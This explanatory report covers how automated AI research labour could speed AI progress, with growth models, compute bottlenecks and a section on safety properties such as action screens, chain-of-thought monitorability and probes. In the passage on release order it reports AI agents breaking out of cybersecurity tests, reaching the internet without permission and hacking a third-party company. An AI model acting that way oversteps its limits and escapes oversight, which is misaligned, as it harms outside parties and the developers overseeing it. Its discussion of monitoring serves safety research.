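# How large increases in automated research labour would affect AI progress and the safety properties of AI systems

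## How AI research is done, and what counts as a safety property

AI research and development is the work of finding better ways to build AI systems. Most of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models learn from enormous amounts of text and then practise on tasks. Until 2025, people did nearly all of this research and development. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and carry out a growing share of the experiments, and the companies aim to automate the rest.

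Research labour means the thinking, coding and experiment-running that goes into AI research, whether people or AI systems do it. An automated researcher is an AI system that does research tasks a human researcher would otherwise do. If automated researchers multiply research labour many times over, it becomes hard to predict how quickly researchers will find better ways of building AI, and whether what people have learned about the safety of current models will still be true of later ones.

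### Models and how companies train them

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that use billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The architecture is the design of that chain, which determines how information flows from the input text to the output. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on automation inside the company, noted that all current frontier models use the same basic architecture, the Transformer. A Transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers and then gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

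Training sets the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, the model reads text and predicts each next token. If it gave the true token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. The average over a large body of unseen text is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Researchers often quote it as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model would have a perplexity of 8 if it always spread its probability equally over eight tokens, one of them correct. After every batch of text, a rule called the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss.

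Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, a program, a person or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the things models learn at this stage include how to solve science problems, write code, and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Researchers use falling pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it gives no information about this stage, where the model learns much of how to behave.

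Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that ends in correct answers.

AI systems now produce some of the training material too. This synthetic data includes prose that one model writes for another to train on. In mathematics and coding, it also includes a model's own attempts at problems, which a checker sorts into successes and failures for the model to learn from. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as a way around the limited supply of internet text and expert demonstrations.

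### One idea, from proposal to release

Take an invented case. A researcher suspects that a new optimiser would bring a model to the same loss with 10% less computing power.

The proposal competes with others for attention and chips, so someone has to judge it worth trying. If it passes, the researcher, or more often now a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs by itself), writes the new rule and trains two small models that differ only in the optimiser. Many ideas fail at this stage because there is no gain, or because the gain disappears once somebody tunes the old optimiser with equal care.

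A gain on a small model may also disappear on a large one. So the team repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, each much more expensive than the last, and extrapolates the trend to the size of a real product. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, as Chan and colleagues note, though cheap experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

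If the optimiser keeps its advantage, it goes into a core training run, which produces the company's next main model. These runs can take three months or more. The run also includes many other changes, to the architecture, the data and the code that spreads the work over thousands of chips, and any of them could interact badly with the optimiser. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how AI has changed its own research, lists what has to go right. Researchers must design the improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the winning idea into the core run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

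After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning and other stages. Before the company releases it, staff and outside evaluators measure what it can do, try to provoke harmful behaviour and decide which safeguards it needs.

In practice the order is less neat, because companies use new models in their own research before releasing them to customers, and safety checks have moved earlier, into training. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of cybersecurity tests, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour (behaviour in line with what its developers intend) throughout training.

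If the company adopts the new optimiser, its training efficiency improves, meaning it needs less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. Improvements like this, which come from better methods, code or data rather than more chips, are called algorithmic progress.

The optimiser used computing power, or compute, in three ways. Its trial runs used experimental compute, the core run used training compute in one large block, and the finished model uses inference compute for every answer it gives, including answers to the company's own researchers. An automated workforce therefore needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, stresses that labour and experimental compute limit each other, because neither good ideas nor the chips to test them are of much use alone.

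Chips can also move between projects quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to similar work on other models.

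### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed figures about themselves. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The May figure counts lines that entered the company's production codebase and that its records attribute to Claude, Anthropic's model. It may well be too low, because the records have gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated files. Company leaders put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. AI's share of code overstates its share of research, because research involves more than writing code.

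Anthropic separates engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). In engineering, people can now give Claude a goal and let it choose the method. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days. In research, Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals.

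Counting code cannot measure that difference, so Anthropic used a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. The institute's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the job into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each task gets a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, labelled "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

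*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) uses this scale to report that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. Reuters, in a story KSL carried as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, added that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work and that none of the work was fully autonomous. According to the story, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the main internal platform at any one time.

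The jump from 1% to 26% in five months is based on ratings that Epoch AI itself calls quite subjective, and a task that moves from level 3 to level 4 counts towards the increase even if daily work changes only modestly. Chan and colleagues describe the 26% as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level supervision. That is a little stronger than the definition, since a person still makes corrections at level 4.

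OpenAI measures its use of research agents in hours. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at list prices. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

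People still intervene often in agents' work. In the six months to July, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had grown too, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI assistance.

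Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. This does not mean that Anthropic had twice OpenAI's level of automation, because OpenAI's ratio covers only its research organisation and an hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a skilled person's work. Shares of work also don't measure speed. The nearest figure for that is an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*.

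### What counts as a safety property

A safety property is a feature of a model, or of how people oversee it, that lowers risk and that someone has tested. Anthropic, for example, screens every action of its internal research agents before it runs, and in August 2026 the screen blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to KSL. This rate alone is not enough to establish that the screen is a safety property. To test it, someone would have to mix in actions known to be harmful and count how many the screen missed.

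Safety properties come in four broad kinds. The first is trained behaviour, which developers instil through reinforcement learning and related stages. For example, the model refuses to help with a bioweapon, admits when it is unsure, and stays within the permissions a user gave it. Developers train the model on examples or scoring rules, then test it on requests it has not seen before. They learn what percentage of a particular set of harmful requests this model refuses after this training. The result depends on how the model generalised from its training, which nobody can yet reliably predict.

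Readable reasoning gives an overseer something to check besides the final answer. If a model is about to cheat on a coding task, the plan may appear in its chain of thought, where a person or a second model can catch it. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell, from a model's outputs and reasoning, whether it is misbehaving. Researchers measure it by building tasks on which some misbehaviour is certain to occur and counting how often the monitor notices. A good score depends on the model doing its hard thinking in writing, and on its training not having taught it to write something other than what drives its answer.

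Other researchers build tools for inspecting a model's internals, and one of the simplest is the probe. Researchers record the activity inside the network while it processes, for example, true and false statements, then fit a formula that distinguishes them. They can use this formula as a rough lie detector. But each probe is fitted to one network, and if a company retrains the same architecture from a different random start, a different pattern of numbers may represent the same concept, so the researchers have to fit the probe again.

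Test results are the remaining kind. Evaluators check whether a model can break into a guarded network or help a novice make a pathogen, and whether it tries to switch off its monitor. A solid finding that a model cannot do something dangerous is a reason to release it with lighter safeguards. The early evidence about Astra instead led OpenAI to tighten security around it while work on other models continued.

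Evaluators obtained all of these findings on particular models built with particular methods. A refusal rate or hacking score describes one model, and developers expect to measure it again for the next. They hope the methods will carry over, so that the same sort of training still produces refusals and the same sort of monitor still catches cheating. The evidence that these methods work comes largely from Transformers that went through pretraining and then reinforcement learning.

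Suppose the invented optimiser works, and the new model reaches the same loss as its predecessor with 10% less compute. By the measure that guided every experiment, only the compute required has changed. But the new rule has reached different weights by a different route, so the company has to rerun its tests for refusals and dangerous abilities, and refit its probes. The old methods would probably still work after such a small change, and the company would mostly lose time. By contrast, a new architecture that let a model reason at length without writing anything down would leave the overseer with no text to read, and retesting could not fix that.

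## The view that more research labour would speed itself up

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea of self-accelerating AI research to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could design better machines. He used the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway process that would follow.

Current proponents mostly defend a narrower claim, that there could be a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve AI methods, code and data so quickly that years of progress would take months or less, without any new chips. They focus on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost as soon as it exists, while better chips usually need years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and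 Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conclude from preliminary evidence that such an explosion is possible. They argue that automated researchers would form an enormous workforce, which could then enlarge itself faster than new ideas get harder to find.

### How large the workforce could be

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce by dividing the number of tokens a company's models can produce in a day by the number that corresponds to one researcher's day of work. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. If the figure for a researcher's day is wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the answer lies between 2 million and 200 million.

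The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which converted OpenAI's token output into a number of workers in two ways in October 2025. The first used the speed of human thought, which is roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's output matched 80 million workers. But GPT-5 often needed far more tokens than that rate implies to finish a software task, and the second conversion, which accounted for this, gave 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate counted only work on tasks that AI could already do. By comparison, all the frontier AI companies together employed about 10,000 people.

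Even the low estimates are far above the present human workforce, but they rest on Chan and colleagues' stated assumption that AI systems with expert-level research ability will cost about as much to run as today's systems. The first such systems might cost far more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to bring the cost down, but at the six-month doubling time they use, a thousandfold reduction would take about five years unless the automated researchers sped up those gains.

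The estimate also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, much of which now serves customers, so a company would have to give up revenue to deploy the whole workforce.

Today's agents are far fewer, and people still direct them. Anthropic runs about 30,000 at a time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond, which is one reason to expect a larger jump once agents work without any human involvement. Companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028.

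The growth rate of this labour may matter more than its size. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. While AI's contribution is small, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research labour starts growing at nearly AI's rate. However, part of that growth comes from buying more chips, and a software-driven explosion would have to happen without additional chips.

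### When the loop accelerates

A huge workforce would speed up research once, but the pace would keep rising only if each round of progress added more research labour than the next round required. Forethought gives a hypothetical example in which one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the number of researchers the same chips can run. After two months, the chips therefore run two researchers.

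Suppose the next doubling needs six papers because the easy ideas are gone. Two researchers take three months to write them. If the requirement triples again, to 18 papers, four researchers take four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

If the requirement rises by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The dividing line is a requirement that exactly doubles each time, which would keep the pace of progress steady.

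The standard growth model, which Chan and colleagues take from the economics of innovation, expresses the same contest in one equation (the sign ^ means "to the power of"):

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and t is time, so dA/dt is the rate at which software improves. E is effective research labour, measured in human-equivalent researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps when it is all added at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but helps less if λ is below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

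Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of software, which is what people usually mean by the pace of progress:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

Research labour raises the pace and past progress lowers it. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, the model makes E proportional to software quality, so E = kA, where k is a fixed number. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

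growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is positive and each improvement in software speeds up progress, whereas if λ is smaller, each improvement slows it. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when r exceeds 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, doubling that effort more than doubles the workforce available for the next round.

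The step from A to E is easiest to defend when software progress reduces the computing power needed to run a model. If a model needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues also consider progress in training efficiency, which lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips. Here they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable. A more capable model could contribute less than extra copies of a weaker one, or much more, since many mediocre researchers may never equal one genius.

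### An accelerating case and a fading one

In their example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of historical estimates for three subfields of AI research, which gives an r of about 1.39. The exponent on A is 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% (1/1.31) as long as the one before.

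The calculation starts from a recent estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. The second doubling takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks.

With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, r is 0.8 and the exponent is −0.2. Each doubling takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long as the one before. After five doublings, the pace has fallen by half.

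| Doubling of software quality | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01: months for this doubling | Months since start | λ = 0.8, β = 1: months for this doubling | Months since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

The fading process never stops, but it takes a little over six years, instead of a year and a half, to make the same 512-fold improvement. It could also begin very fast if full automation gave research a large initial push. Forethought works through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling takes one month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. An r below 1 rules out sustained acceleration, but software in this case still improves about thirtyfold within a year.

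The accelerating example uses a generous λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually set λ at 1 or below because people working in parallel get in each other's way. λ affects how quickly progress accelerates even when r stays the same. If λ were 0.6, with β lowered to keep r at 1.39, the pace would take about three years to rise tenfold, about twice as long as in the example. On the other hand, the example starts at today's pace and leaves out any initial jump from the arrival of millions of automated researchers.

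If the 76% pattern continued for ever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this. Such a curve can describe part of a process well and then fail as the process nears a limit, as exponential growth does when it is used to describe a spreading population. Economists have also tested these equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows how well they describe a field that doubles in weeks.

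Ord also shows that the sharp divide between progress that fades and progress that becomes infinite arises partly because the equation uses powers of A. If the rate of improvement were proportional to A × log(A), progress would grow faster than any exponential but would not become infinite in finite time. When A stands for efficiency, the model describes what he calls a "labour explosion", a rapid increase in the number of researchers of fixed ability. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their time to make their successors more intelligent.

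### How fast and how far

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, adds an initial jump in research labour, compute for experiments and an upper limit to the basic model. Its scenario begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which raises research labour 900-fold. For a company with 2,000 researchers, that is equivalent to 1.8 million people, just below the range that Chan and colleagues give.

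In a simple calculation by Davidson and Houlden, a 900-fold increase in research labour makes progress 15 times as fast. The calculation keeps experimental compute fixed and assumes that labour and compute contribute equally to research. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5. Speed helps more because faster researchers finish sequential steps sooner, while parallel researchers often duplicate work. Surveys of AI researchers pointed to speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

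They then ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from a range:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years' worth of AI progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median for r comes from adjusting one historical estimate five times, sometimes up and sometimes down. The least certain input is how far software is from its limits. To estimate it, Davidson and Houlden estimated how much less efficiently AI learns than a person, then added guesses about how far human learning falls short of the best possible. In the model, r declines steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

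In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. Within four months, about 40% of runs had at least three years of progress and about 10% had at least ten. A "year of progress" means a year at the pace of 2020 to 2024, from better software and more computing power together. For comparison, three years separated GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

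Much of the 60% follows from simple arithmetic. Forethought attributes half of past AI progress to software, so three years of AI progress equals six years of software progress. An eightfold speed-up that lasted a year would exceed that, even with no further acceleration. With every input at its median, the loop adds little, because each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the last, and r falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. Ten years of AI progress in one year is much harder to achieve, because software would have to advance at twenty times its old pace for the whole year. That usually requires distant limits and either a large initial jump or an r well above 1.

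When Davidson and Houlden adjusted their model to include the time needed to train each new AI system from scratch, the results barely changed. Letting AI's contribution build up gradually before full automation raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, though that version also used more favourable inputs. They think progress thirty times as fast for a year would need a major change in how AI works.

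These percentages depend on the authors' judgements about the inputs, and the authors say they put little faith in the exact numbers. Some simplifications make the estimates too low, notably the assumption that a company adds no chips after automation. Others make them too high, such as leaving out pauses for safety checks or for people to understand what the automated researchers have found.

### Efficiency and capability

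All these calculations represent AI software by a single quantity, which means that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

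Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of computing power produces on the tasks AI can do. Doing the same task better therefore counts as efficiency, although most people would call it capability. The model holds the human staff and the chips fixed.

If AI quickly becomes more efficient but not more capable, it does its own tasks ever more cheaply while people still have to do the rest. In the strictest version of the model, where no task can substitute for another, automating 90% of the work lets the same staff support at most ten times as much research, however efficient AI becomes. Automating 99% raises the limit to a hundred times. Research can keep accelerating only if the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking.

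If AI systems become more capable but not more efficient, the ceiling on progress rises, but there is too little labour to reach it because the same chips are spread across more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of automated researchers.

The single condition on r therefore becomes two. Efficiency and the ceiling set by human-only tasks both have to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the slower-growing of the two determines the pace.

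Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Pooled estimates suggest that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of frontier companies has been growing about 2.4-fold, so efficiency has grown only slightly faster than research labour.

The return on capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate depends mainly on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Data on how long tasks take people suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work that only humans can do. These data come mostly from software tasks with automatic scoring, which may be easier to automate than deciding what to research.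 Anthropic's ratings of its own research tasks would match research work more closely, but the company publishes only totals.

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the constraint is more robust, because efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws.

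Compounding acceleration does not require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate even though the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero, provided that share shrinks fast enough. Impressive new abilities are weaker evidence for this acceleration than they seem. The jump in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, for example, is mainly evidence of capability, the condition that already looks likely to hold. More capable models would not sustain the acceleration unless they also did more research per chip, which weakens the version of the argument in which better training alone enlarges the workforce.

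The most useful thing to measure is how efficiently AI can do a fixed piece of work, because learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Forethought had also tried counting only improvements in running efficiency, and its estimate of r fell to between 1 and 2, so Tadepalli's 1.07 is at the lower end of a range that proponents had already considered. At 1.07, a 6% reduction in the return on efficiency would prevent the explosion.

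Automated researchers might be better than the best people at choosing what to investigate, and some forecasts rely heavily on that possibility. Tadepalli's model counts this skill only as extra efficiency on an existing task, so it could underestimate the skill's effect. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

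## The view that compute, time and remaining human tasks would hold progress back

Tom Davidson, who built much of the case for a software-driven intelligence explosion, thinks the best objection to it is that a shortage of compute for experiments would limit progress. He sets out the objection and tries to answer it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company that acquired a million automated researchers would have far more ideas but the same chips to test them on. The researchers could run experiments with less compute and choose them better, but a sceptic expects those savings to run out and progress to slow, because each new idea takes more experiments than the last.

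More chips would not remove every obstacle, because some research steps can't start until others finish, and people may still have to do part of the work.

### How much labour can do with a fixed stock of chips

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other, such as workers and machines in a factory. It has a constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that one input stands in for the other equally easily at every scale. Davidson applies it to AI research:

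Y = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, each as a multiple of its level today. The weight α (alpha) measures how much compute matters relative to labour. Davidson sets it at 0.5, so a 1% increase in either input today would raise the pace by about 0.5%. ρ (rho) determines how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ).

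When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves only the compute term. If ρ is −0.2 and labour rises tenfold while compute stays the same, L^ρ falls to 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives about 2.8 times the original pace. A hundred times the labour gives 6 times the pace, and even unlimited labour gives only 32 times. If ρ is −1, the pace can never more than double.

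| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times | Pace with 10,000 times | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 23 | 102 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
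| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At ten times today's labour, values of ρ from −0.4 to 0 give a pace between 2.4 and 3.2 times today's, so we would learn little from the first stages of automation about where the ceiling is. At ten thousand times today's labour, the same values give a pace between 5 and 100 times today's. If a company with 2,000 researchers added the 20 million that Chan and colleagues estimate, its labour would go straight to about ten thousand times today's level.

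The ceilings also depend heavily on α, the weight on compute. At ρ = −0.2, an α of 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 6, and an α of 0.3 raises it to about 410. Companies pay a great deal for both top researchers and chips, which suggests that neither is yet the only constraint, but this doesn't show that the two matter equally.

If the formula holds, the returns to research effort, r, fall as research labour grows. Today 1% more labour adds 0.5% to the pace of progress. With ρ at −0.2, after a hundredfold increase in labour, another 1% would add only about 0.28%. Eventually r falls below 1, even if it started well above 1, so an explosion could start and then fade.

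Economists' estimates of ρ, which come from other industries, range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI took a value of about −0.4 from US manufacturing and argued that a bottleneck this strong would end a software-only explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. In Davidson's version of the formula, the same value would cap the pace of progress at about six times today's.

### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

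Davidson's most direct reply is that researchers need experiments, and they can run more of them even if the number of chips doesn't grow. When better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. In the formula, K then grows along with L, which raises the ceiling.

A sceptic can answer that the only experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, say those that use 1% of a company's compute. Efficiency gains don't increase the number of these experiments a company can run. Davidson responds that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He also notes that in the ten years before he wrote, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet he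 sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the number of researchers also grew over those years, which could have hidden a slowdown. A leading company with a rising budget could also have kept up its own large experiments while the world's total fell.

How far small experiments can replace large ones is harder to settle by argument. Companies now pay for large-scale comparisons because results from small runs don't always hold at larger scale. If automated researchers could predict from tiny runs whether a new optimiser would keep its advantage in large ones, a company could skip most of these expensive comparisons.

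Abundant labour could also get more out of each experiment. Automated researchers could design better tests, stop unpromising runs early and speed up every piece of software the runs depend on. Davidson notes that a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities, so estimates from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck. Those estimates also cover only the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the company's best. The sample is very small, but even half that effect would be large.

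Davidson also replies that research could be reorganised to rely less on compute. Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. This could take people decades, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers might do it in days or weeks, perhaps by moving to methods that need few large experiments, such as improving the software around an existing model. Researchers would then use whichever methods compute restricted least, so a sceptic would have to show that a lack of compute would prevent progress with all of them.

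All of these estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several powers of ten. Davidson treats this as a reason to distrust the low ceilings, but it is an equally good reason to distrust a forecast with no ceiling.

Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He acknowledges that someone who doesn't share this intuition can accept a low ceiling. He expects compute to matter mostly in the late stages of an explosion, since values in his range give similar results at first. But with a thousand times the labour, progress is 32 times faster if ρ is 0 and 10 times faster if it is −0.2.

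Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite these bottlenecks, software improvements produce as much AI progress in a single year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would, without new hardware. Compressing a few years of progress into one would require much smaller software improvements.

### Work that has to happen in order

Each step of a training run starts from the weights that the last one produced. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but it still can't start a step before the previous one has finished. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends one month designing a model and three months on the core run. If automated researchers did all the design work instantly, a new model would still take three months, so the company would produce models only a third faster.

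The growth equation behind most forecasts sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. It allows for duplicated effort through λ, but each doubling of the workforce still raises the pace by the same proportion, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once.

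Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, the amount of useful research depends on either the available workforce or the workforce that current tools can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. At any given time, tools can keep only a finite workforce usefully busy, and raising that limit also takes research.

When automation makes the workforce grow very fast, the outcome depends on how quickly its tools improve. If they keep up with the workforce, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion would still happen, but more slowly. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. In this model, an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

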